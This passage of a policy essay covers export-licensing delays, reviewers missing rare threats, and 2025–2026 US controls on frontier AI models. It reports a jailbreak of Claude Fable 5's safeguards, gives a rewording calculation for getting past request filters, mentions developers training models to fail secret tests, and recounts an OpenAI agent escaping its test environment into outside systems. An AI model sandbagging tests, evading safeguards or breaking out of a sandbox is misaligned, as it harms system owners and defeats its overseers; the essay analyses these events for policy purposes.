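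The departures explain less of the rise in average processing time, from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. A July 2026 letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites those two figures to argue that work has "ground to a halt" under the Bureau's current leadership. But the average was already 60 days in 2024, according to the Bureau, so nearly all of the increase came before that leadership took over. The Bureau also points out that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025.

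Little's law gives a rough estimate of the backlog. In a steady queue, the number of files waiting equals the number processed per day multiplied by the average wait in days. That was 104 × 38, or about 4,000 files, in 2023 and 84 × 62, or about 5,200, in 2025. The queue grew by roughly 30% even though the Bureau was processing fewer applications.

The true backlog could be larger, because the official average covers only finished applications. Suppose the Bureau decides 90 applications in 30 days each and holds another ten indefinitely. Its average is 30 days. If it decides those ten after two years, the average rises to 100 days, so the statistics get worse when the held applications are cleared.

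Sales to uncontentious buyers have also been delayed. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to sell chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, according to Transport Topics. Britain's licensing office seems quicker. The government's *Strategic export controls commentary* reports that the office closed 66% of standard applications within 20 working days in early 2026 and 92% within 60. However, Britain made only about 11,000 such decisions in 2025, and its mix of goods and buyers is different.

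The Bureau emphasises how few licences it now grants for companies on the Entity List. It approved 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025, and only for unusual situations such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 over its term, which the Bureau calls "rubber-stamping". These figures show that a strict default can become stricter in practice without anyone rewriting it, but not how much of the change came from refusals and how much from undecided applications.

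### What exporters report

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, surveyed exporters in July 2026. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 66% of them had applications pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Most said comparable licences used to take one to three months. More than half complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers, and some could not reach them by telephone.

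The survey also covered the cost of delay. Of the companies that answered, 73% said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors, and 36% said they had lost at least tens of millions of dollars. For 82%, foreign suppliers had products comparable to those in the pending applications, so many of the delays may protect nobody.

The survey's 31 respondents were all exporters with an interest in faster approval, and some questions got only about 20 answers. The percentages for lost sales and foreign products are all consistent with 11 or 22 companies answering, so a single answer could change them by five to nine points. The companies also judged for themselves whether a foreign product was comparable.

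An earlier survey, CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, had similar results. It drew on responses from 31 exporters between January and March 2026, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. Of the respondents, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. CSIS warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The results can be consistent with the official average of 62 days, since these companies sell sensitive products and the official average covers everything the Bureau licenses.

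Several respondents told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for guidance from the Bureau's leaders. Companies that sold mainly to China reported a median review of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, although there were only seven others. If leaders are holding these applications, hiring more reviewers won't release them. The hold then works like an unpublished presumption of denial, since the exporter can't sell and has no decision to challenge.

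Delay also makes access to officials more valuable. Some companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections at the Bureau just to find out where an application stood, which small exporters are less able to afford. Other companies had stopped pursuing certain sales because they could not predict the timing.

### Reviewers miss what they rarely see

Even reviewers who aren't overworked can become less careful because nearly every file they read is harmless. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues tested whether people overlook things that seldom appear. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when a tool appeared in only 1% of 2,000 trials.

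People searching for tools also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, attributes this partly to a shift in how much evidence people needed before reporting a tool. This resembles drift in licensing because the task stayed the same while the standard changed.

Radiologists show the same effect as volunteers. Wolfe and colleagues gave radiologists 100 breast scans, half of which showed cancer. They also mixed the same 100 scans into the hospital's normal work over many months, where cancer was rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work, more than double the rate when half the scans showed cancer. Detection may be even worse when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening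 game found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often noticed a rare target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They repeated the experiment with 20 young adults and let half of them correct their previous answer.

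| Share of images with a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When participants could correct their answers, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity would matter much for radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The later experiment with radiologists is evidence against this, though hasty answers may still explain much of the effect in quick tasks.

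Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation for why people miss rare targets. They interrupted 60 people during a search to ask whether their minds were wandering. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. If this also holds for officials, shorter sessions and more varied work might help more than telling them to be careful.

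### Small departures become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower kind of drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they studied it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Later flights came back with more damage, and each safe return made it easier to accept the next departure from the design.

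Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". She argued that the people involved had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each decision looked reasonable beside the previous one, and few people compared it with the original standard.

Licensing officials' standards could slip in the same way. Suppose a reviewer approves a sale although the buyer has not said exactly where a machine will go. Nothing bad comes to light, so the next reviewer treats the gap as ordinary. Reviewers do consult earlier cases, and Defense Department officials told GAO that they had discovered missing conditions while searching old licences for precedents. If they had not noticed the omission, later licences based on those could have left out the same conditions.

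Licensing officials also learn less from experience than shuttle engineers did. The engineers could examine the seals after a flight, but the Bureau checks only about one delivered item for every 17 applications it processes. A buyer who misuses an item will try to hide the misuse, so a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that past approvals were sound.

Vaughan's book shows how standards can drift through a detailed study of one disaster, chosen because it was a disaster. Other organisations may have relaxed similar standards for good reasons and without harm, so the book can't be used to estimate how often drift happens in licensing.

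Standards can also drift towards strictness. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts missing rare targets with a second effect, in which people count more things as targets once clear examples become scarce. A reviewer who no longer sees obvious smugglers might start to treat ordinary gaps in paperwork as suspicious.

### From the experiments to the licensing office

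An export review may last weeks, rather than the three seconds of a glance at a picture, and several departments may read the file, so people have more chances to correct a hasty answer. The warning sign may be a company's ownership or an implausible quantity. But unlike tumours, applicants who intend harm try to look normal. Reviewers can also miss a warning because they never receive it. Energy Department officials told GAO that they did not always know when the Bureau had prepared a background report on a foreign buyer.

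The experiments are therefore a reason to test for the effect in licensing, but they don't show how large it would be there. An effect as large as the one in radiologists would matter. If rarity doubled the share of harmful applicants that reviewers missed, from 20% to 40%, the yield in the worked example would fall from 0.49B to 0.09B, leaving little to justify the review.

### Test files, audits and expiry dates

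Inserting known test cases into the normal workload has the best experimental support as a remedy for missed rare cases. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier project tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms.

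In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried spreading the test cases out. Their 102 students searched 250 ordinary images, a tenth of which contained a target, with and without extra practice targets and feedback. The practice targets improved detection without significantly increasing false alarms, but they mainly helped students find targets that resembled the practice ones. Many countries already require airports to use a similar system that projects images of fictitious weapons into scans of real luggage.

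A licensing agency could do the same with invented applications based on past smuggling cases, as long as it withdrew them before issuing a licence. These tests would probably help reviewers spot old tricks more than new ones, but they would also measure performance. Of 25 harmful test files, a reviewer who catches 80% should stop about 20, and one who catches 40% about ten. An agency could therefore find out fairly cheaply whether its reviewers are good enough to justify case-by-case review.

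However, test cases may add little where several people already check the same work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that test cases did not improve on having two people read each scan. The evidence on second readers is mixed, since Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another in which one did not.

Audits, like those in the 2026 pathogen policy, can uncover departures from a standard. GAO's audit revealed the removed licence conditions, and the Commerce Department accepted all four of its recommendations. It is not yet known whether decisions have improved as a result. An ordinary audit may also miss drift if the auditors' standards have shifted with the reviewers'. A better test would be to mix files from five or ten years ago into the current workload, without the original decisions, and see whether today's reviewers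 decide them the same way.

Expiry dates, also called sunset clauses, have a less encouraging record. They are meant to force lawmakers to reconsider a rule. The Export Control Act of 1949 was due to lapse in 1951, but Congress renewed it largely unchanged for almost 20 years, according to Fergusson and colleagues. A later export control law expired in 2001, but the government kept the controls in force under emergency powers. The 2018 law has no expiry date.

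Expiry dates may work better for individual permissions, because a reviewer has to look at the buyer again at each renewal. But renewals also add to the reviewers' workload. In the earlier example, the agency can review 500 files carefully, so if 100 of them are renewals, only 400 can be new applications.

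## Access to frontier AI models in 2025 and 2026

The US government first set a default for exporting AI models in January 2025, so no agency can check its decisions on them against files from ten years ago. That default was a presumption of denial, which the government never enforced. It then invited developers to submit models voluntarily, and in June 2026 it cut off access to two models by letter. By then, developers had begun to set their own defaults.

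### The January 2025 control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered chips and model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) that took 10²⁶ or more computational operations to train. The Bureau used training computation as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The licence requirement applied to every destination, including close allies.

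The Bureau chose the strict default mainly because a mistake would be hard to undo. A terrorist group that obtained the weights of an advanced model might gain "permanent access" to everything the model could do, and anyone with a copy could send it around the world in moments. The Bureau also expected that slowing the spread of each new generation of models would give people time to understand its risks and develop safeguards, the kind of learning the argument for waiting depends on. Its claim that a presumption of denial would ensure a "consistent level of scrutiny" is less convincing, because officials can scrutinise every application just as consistently under case-by-case review.

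Summaries of the rule differ on how strict it was because the Bureau's explanation is inconsistent. One passage applies the presumption of denial to "every license application" for these weights. Another applies it to most of the world but presumes approval for a list of 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The binding text presumes denial only if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters outside the United States and the 18 partners, and it sets no default for anyone else. A Brazilian company would therefore have faced a presumption of denial even for a data centre in France.

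Companies from the partner countries would seldom have needed a licence, because a licence exception covered them. They could keep the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, as long as the building and its computers met certain security standards. Companies had to store the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, vet their staff, and limit how fast information could leave the system so that a thief could not quietly copy the weights.

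| What a foreign company wanted | Treatment under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Closed weights, for a company from a partner country with the required security | Licence exception |
| Closed weights, for a company from a partner country without that security | Licence needed, with approval presumed in the Bureau's explanation but not in the binding text |
| Closed weights, for a company from anywhere else | Presumption of denial |
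| Published weights | No licence needed |
| Use of a closed model over the internet | No new restriction |

The exemptions in the last two rows covered most of the ways people abroad use AI. The Bureau exempted open models because it knew of none above the threshold and thought their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The control would therefore have covered fewer models each time someone published a better open model, which built foreign availability into the rule. The Bureau exempted use over the internet because it wanted people everywhere to benefit from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure buildings.

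Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. The government never applied the presumption to anyone, so this episode doesn't show whether it would have held or how many companies it would have discouraged.

### Developers' own restrictions

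The AI company Anthropic set the next important default in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had a marked ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first.

This worked like a presumption of denial for everyone outside the programme, with a private company as the reviewer. It also resembled the staged release in Gans's model, in which a bank can search its software before an attacker can.

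On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic had previously chosen who could use such models. Now anyone could sign up, but safeguards screened requests and sent some to a weaker model.

A developer has some advantages over a licensing office in reviewing access. It can see what people ask its model to do, while an export official sees only the applicant's stated plans. It can also withdraw access within minutes, so a mistaken approval is easier to reverse than one that led to the delivery of a machine, unless someone has already used the model to break into a system. But the developer earns money from each customer it accepts, and a customer it refuses has nowhere to appeal.

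Screening requests and screening users also fail in different ways. A company that wrongly admits one dishonest organisation has one dangerous user, but if someone discovers a way around the safeguards on requests, every user can copy it. If those safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who rewords a request 200 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of getting at least one through. A developer can reduce this chance by suspending accounts after repeated refusals, though the attacker can open new ones.

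### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before the release of Fable 5. The administration presented it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country's lead in AI. In the order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump blames "overly burdensome regulation" for stifling innovation but accepts that advanced models raise new security problems.

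Much of the order concerns cyber defence. It directed agencies to protect government computers, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools (including frontier models where appropriate), and to set up a clearinghouse for companies and officials to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches.

The part on releasing models gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". In the same period, agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model met the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

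The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a developer that follows every step would first wait for the government, then release the model to the partners, and only later to everyone else. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

Unlike the threshold in the January 2025 rule, which was a count of training operations, this one depends on a classified test. A developer can count operations itself, and usually knows the total before training begins, but it cannot run the classified test and has to ask whether its model meets the threshold. A test of what a model can do should still match the danger better than a count of operations, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. But the classified test covers only hacking. It would miss a model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful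 to someone making a biological weapon, one of the dangers the Bureau cited in 2025.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), early access to a model gives officials time to find weaknesses and possible misuse before its public release. The plan could fall short, according to the same report, if developers decline to take part, the definition covers too few models, or 30 days is too short to find the problems. Collecting sensitive details about many models in government systems would also give spies a reason to attack those systems, and the order provides no new money for the work.

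The executive order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models, and it sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised developers that declining might put them at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts or early access to federal security resources. They also noted that the Biden administration had secured voluntary promises of safety testing from leading developers in 2023, so the approach was less new than the order's language suggests.

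The disclaimer only stops officials from using this part of the order to create a licensing system. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including export control.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The requirement covered people from every country, whether they lived abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The 2025 rule on weights, by contrast, exempted permanent employees of American and partner-country companies.

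The government had a serious reason to act. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone who used it could get help finding unknown software weaknesses and writing working code to exploit them. If the warning was right, each day of access gave attackers more time, and an ordinary rule would have taken far longer to write than a letter. Mayer Brown doubts the letter's legal basis but accepts that public evidence supported the concern about foreign military intelligence services.

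Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A company can guess a user's location from an internet connection, but it generally cannot tell the nationality of someone in Chicago. An order aimed at foreigners therefore became close to a flat ban for Americans as well. Either officials expected this and used an export rule to withdraw a product at home, or they misjudged how the service worked, which is an easy mistake when an agency acts quickly on a technology it has never licensed.

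On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the requirement for Fable 5, the model meant for the public. This order of events makes sense if officials trusted known users more than they trusted the safeguards.

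Neither letter was a decision on a licence application, so neither had to go through the departments and committees that review ordinary exports. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State had no formal chance to recommend a different outcome, and no 30-day or 90-day deadline applied. Ten days before Commerce stopped Fable, Executive Order 14409 had given the leading role in reviewing frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and required them only to consult Commerce.

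By November 2026 Anthropic had made a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, generally available, so the public regained access to this line of models within about five months. The June letter named two specific models, and such a letter does not automatically cover their successors.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter relied on two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to apply that regulation to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

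A more basic difficulty is that export controls apply only to exports. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is released to them. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

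The Bureau's earlier decisions mostly favour Anthropic's customers. Since 2009 it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export, and in 2016 it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology was not a release. It also does not treat sharing a program's machine-readable version with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The 2025 rule on weights also did not restrict internet access.

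One of the department's remaining arguments is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access is partly like giving away the model. But this supports limiting how many questions a customer can ask more than it supports cutting off someone who asks three a day.

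The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for making a controlled item. The user plainly receives the answer. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter controlled the two models themselves and did not identify any such items. A narrower letter, such as one covering answers that contained working attack code, would have been easier to defend, though perhaps harder for Anthropic to obey while its safeguards had a known vulnerability.

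On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the models were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some other trade restrictions. A lawsuit is a slow way to regain access to a service, and a customer whose access is restored loses much of its reason to sue. The dispute can therefore end before a court settles the legal question, leaving other developers still uncertain about the law.

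Later in the year, the Bureau of Industry and Security took a different route when it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Its November rule applies the licence requirement to the chips in a data centre, which are physical goods that the export law clearly covers. The Bureau may have done this because it doubted its power over remote access, or because chips are easier to track. Congress has been considering a bill to give the Bureau explicit power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now.

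### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, which it had planned to open to everyone. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities. It said it was starting, at the government's request, with "a small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news", but the company described it as a short-term step and the best path to wider release while it worked out a repeatable process with the government.

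*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The restriction had lasted 12 days. If a model stays at the frontier for six months, 12 days is about 7% of that time, and a full 30-day review would take about 16%. Export licences took an average of 62 days in 2025, so the government cleared GPT-5.6 quickly by its own standards. The net effect of the wait depends on what defenders did with it, and nobody has published a count of the weaknesses they repaired in those 12 days.

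The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. Three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The administration had still not published it as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

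A month later the framework was still unpublished. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release.

There is a good case for keeping the framework's hacking tests secret. If developers could see them, they could train a model to do badly on them, and a published threshold might reveal to foreign governments which abilities American officials fear most. But neither risk is a reason for the administration to hide the time limits, how it chooses trusted partners, or what a developer should do if it disagrees with a result. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes its procedures for export licences and still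 keeps its intelligence secret.

On 29 September President Trump brought technology executives together to sign another voluntary arrangement, which Leong (2026) describes in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* as a framework for self-regulation. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

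### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The administration maintains that developers choose whether to take part. The order describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims any licensing, and OpenAI described what it received as a request. On this view, the letter to Anthropic was a separate matter. Officials learned of a specific failure in one product, used an existing export law, and began to relax the restriction within two weeks.

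Critics reply that a request made after such a letter is not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, argues that the order created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this. The Center for American Progress likewise calls the programme voluntary "in name only" and thinks OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

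The Center also suspects political motives. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it began trying to designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI had signed a contract with the same department, yet the government asked it to hold back its model too, which suggests that concern about hacking was at least part of the explanation. But the request to OpenAI led to a 12-day delay, while the order to Anthropic took its products away from every customer. The difference could reflect politics, or the fact that Fable was already public and had a reported flaw in its safeguards. The Center concedes that the action over Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

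OpenAI's compliance shows that the government can get a delay by asking, but no developer is known to have refused, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. If a developer refused and released its model without punishment, the programme would look voluntary, whereas if the Commerce Department responded with a letter, the critics would be right that it isn't. Until then, the possibility of a letter is probably much of the reason developers comply, even if nobody explicitly threatens to send one.

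Whatever its name, the process gives a developer less protection than an ordinary export licence does.

| | Export licence | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company take part? | Yes | No, according to the order |
| Test | Published | Classified |
| Procedure | Published | Unpublished as of October 2026 |
| Time limit | 90 days, with pauses | Up to 30 days before release to partners, and no limit on the partners' head start |
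| Reasons for a refusal | Written notice | The order requires none |
| Right to challenge the outcome | Appeal within the department | The order creates no enforceable right |

The review broadly resembles the British rule on low-risk work with genetically modified microorganisms, under which a laboratory notifies the regulator and may start after 45 days unless the regulator objects. The laboratory can rely on that date. But an AI developer that hears nothing for 30 days may release its model under the order, though it can't be sure that a letter won't follow.

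Secrecy also makes the choice of trusted partners hard to check. Early access to a powerful model is worth a lot to a bank or a software company, so it invites the kind of lobbying that surrounds chip licences. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily find out if it had, because neither the partners' names nor the standard for choosing them is public. The NSA judges how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are, but as an intelligence agency it may also want to use them.

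Levi and colleagues note that commentators have called a voluntary approach inadequate for the threats some models pose. The developers that care least about safety are also the most likely to stay out of a voluntary review, so it may cover only the careful ones. Officials can partly close this gap with an is-informed letter, but only after they learn that something is wrong. In Anthropic's case, they learned this after the public already had the model.

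### China, Europe and Britain

China has a stricter default. Its registration requirement for public generative AI services works as a licence, so a developer that hears nothing has to wait. But because this is a legal requirement, a Chinese company knows before it starts that it needs permission, while an American company has to guess how much weight to give a government request.

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models, with significant penalties for breaking them, though it doesn't require approval before launch. Developers decide whether to release a model, and regulators can punish a bad decision afterwards, but a fine can't retrieve weights that someone has already downloaded.

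Britain's AI Security Institute has agreements with developers to test frontier models before release. Levi and colleagues consider this a more established role for government than the American framework, although both are voluntary. They call the American approach "comparatively light-touch" beside Europe's, which fairly describes the order's text. In practice, however, the United States had by then taken a leading model away from all its users three days after launch, which neither British testers nor European regulators had done.

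## Which default suits which kind of AI release

A developer can release an AI model in four ways: by publishing the weights for anyone to download, sending closed weights to a data centre abroad, opening a hosted model to everyone who signs up, or opening it to a few chosen partners. A default that suits one kind of release may suit another badly.

| Kind of release | Can the developer undo it? | Legitimate users | Equivalent elsewhere | What a test must establish |
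|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | No | Anyone, mostly unknown to the developer | Open models some months behind the best closed ones | What the model can do once others have removed its safeguards |
| Sending closed weights abroad | Only if nobody has copied them | A few companies with data centres | The same model over the internet | Whether the site can keep the weights secure |
| Opening a hosted model to everyone | Yes, but not harm already done | Millions of people | Rival hosted models and weaker open ones | Whether the safeguards hold |
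| Opening a hosted model to partners | Yes, one partner at a time | Perhaps a hundred organisations | The same | Whether each partner is trustworthy |

### Publishing weights

When an agency lets a developer publish a model's weights, it in effect approves everyone who will ever download them, whereas an agency that licenses an export judges one buyer. If one user in a million would cause serious harm, ten million users would include about ten such people. Some misuse is therefore close to certain, and the agency has to ask how much of it would happen even without the release.

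The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Suppose the gap is six months, and publishing a new American model would bring $1.5 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion in harm each month. Refusing permission would save $0.5 billion a month until a foreign developer published something similar, or $3 billion over the six months. If software companies used those months to repair weaknesses that would otherwise have cost $5 billion, the refusal would be worth $8 billion.

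Refusing to allow the release of a model no more capable than the best open one does not delay the spread of dangerous abilities. A government could therefore let developers publish such models freely and presume denial only for models well ahead of the best open one in dangerous abilities. The January 2025 rule on weights made a similar comparison. The drawback is that the most permissive foreign developer would in effect set the American standard. But a stricter standard would restrict American developers without keeping the technology from anyone else.

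At least one member of Congress takes foreign open models seriously as an alternative. Representative Josh Gottheimer has introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese open-weight models or using them on government systems (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*), but would not stop a criminal from downloading one.

Advocates of open weights argue that researchers can examine a published model, small companies can adapt it, and nobody can cut them off from it. The June order against Anthropic strengthened the last argument, because a business running its own copy of a model would have kept working when Fable 5 went offline. For the same reason, no government can cut off a dangerous user who has a copy.

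### Sending closed weights abroad

A foreign company that receives closed weights may not intend to publish them, so the main danger is theft. If the company returns the weights, it is hard to check that no other copy exists, so a mistaken approval could be as permanent as publication.

The other conditions for a strict default also hold. There are few applicants, and inspectors can visit their buildings. A refused company can usually still use the same model over the internet, so it loses less than it would if all access were cut off. A presumption of denial with an exception for secure sites therefore suits this kind of release. The January 2025 rule provided roughly that, though whether it chose the right partner countries is a separate question.

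Refusal still has a downside for foreign governments and companies that want a model the United States cannot switch off. The June order gave them more reason to want one. American officials may see foreign dependence on American models as an advantage, so the two sides could agree about the risk of theft but disagree about the default.

### Opening a hosted model to everyone

A hosted model has too many users to review individually, but the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access within minutes. This favours a presumption of approval, with a power to stop the service quickly. The main argument for checking before release is that attackers could do lasting damage in the first few days, for instance by using the model to find unknown weaknesses in hospital software.

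A review before every launch would also have to keep up with the developers. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November, as Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. That is about one every 12 days. If each had spent 30 days in review, the maximum under Executive Order 14409, two or three Google models would have been under review at any time. With three developers releasing at that pace, there would have been about seven. A team that could test only one model at a time would have needed 120 days for Google's four, and the fourth would have waited about ten weeks.

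Many new versions probably don't need a full review. But an agency that exempts minor updates must decide which updates are minor, and developers have a reason to describe a large change as a small one.

### Opening it to chosen partners

Partners are the easiest users to review. An official can look at each organisation's security and its reason for wanting the model, and the developer can end one partner's access without affecting the rest. According to Mills, the Commerce Department's second letter let about 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Case-by-case review is practical for a group of that size.

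Its weakness is that an unpublished standard allows favouritism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish criteria based on what a partner does. A water company could then see whether running critical infrastructure was enough to qualify. Published criteria would not prevent biased decisions, but they would make it easier for a rejected applicant to show bias.

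### What the tests can establish

AI models become harder to test as they improve, as METR, an organisation that evaluates them, reported in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. One of METR's measures is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

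The amount of work required is probably part of the difficulty. Suppose testers want 20 tasks of that length and ask three skilled people to attempt each one, to measure how long it takes. This would take 1,620 hours, or about 40 working weeks for one person. Less than four months later, tasks that challenged the newest models would require twice as many hours.

Tests are also better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. If a model fails to write working attack code, the testers may not have found the right way to ask. This matters less for a hosted model, because the developer can respond when a user finds a better way. Published weights can't be recalled, so the same inconclusive result could justify launching a hosted model but withholding its weights.

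The testing itself can go wrong. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent used two models, one an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the evaluation. No default for release would have prevented this, because the company had not released the prototype.

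Any official review also depends on the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. If one review occupied ten specialists for 30 days, seven simultaneous reviews would occupy 70. A draft bill that two House members circulated in June would write the center into law and authorise $100 million a year for it in fiscal 2027–2029, FedScoop reported. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill would also let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. The sponsors evidently expect recruitment to be difficult, since AI companies want the same people.

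### Four answers to the question of who decides

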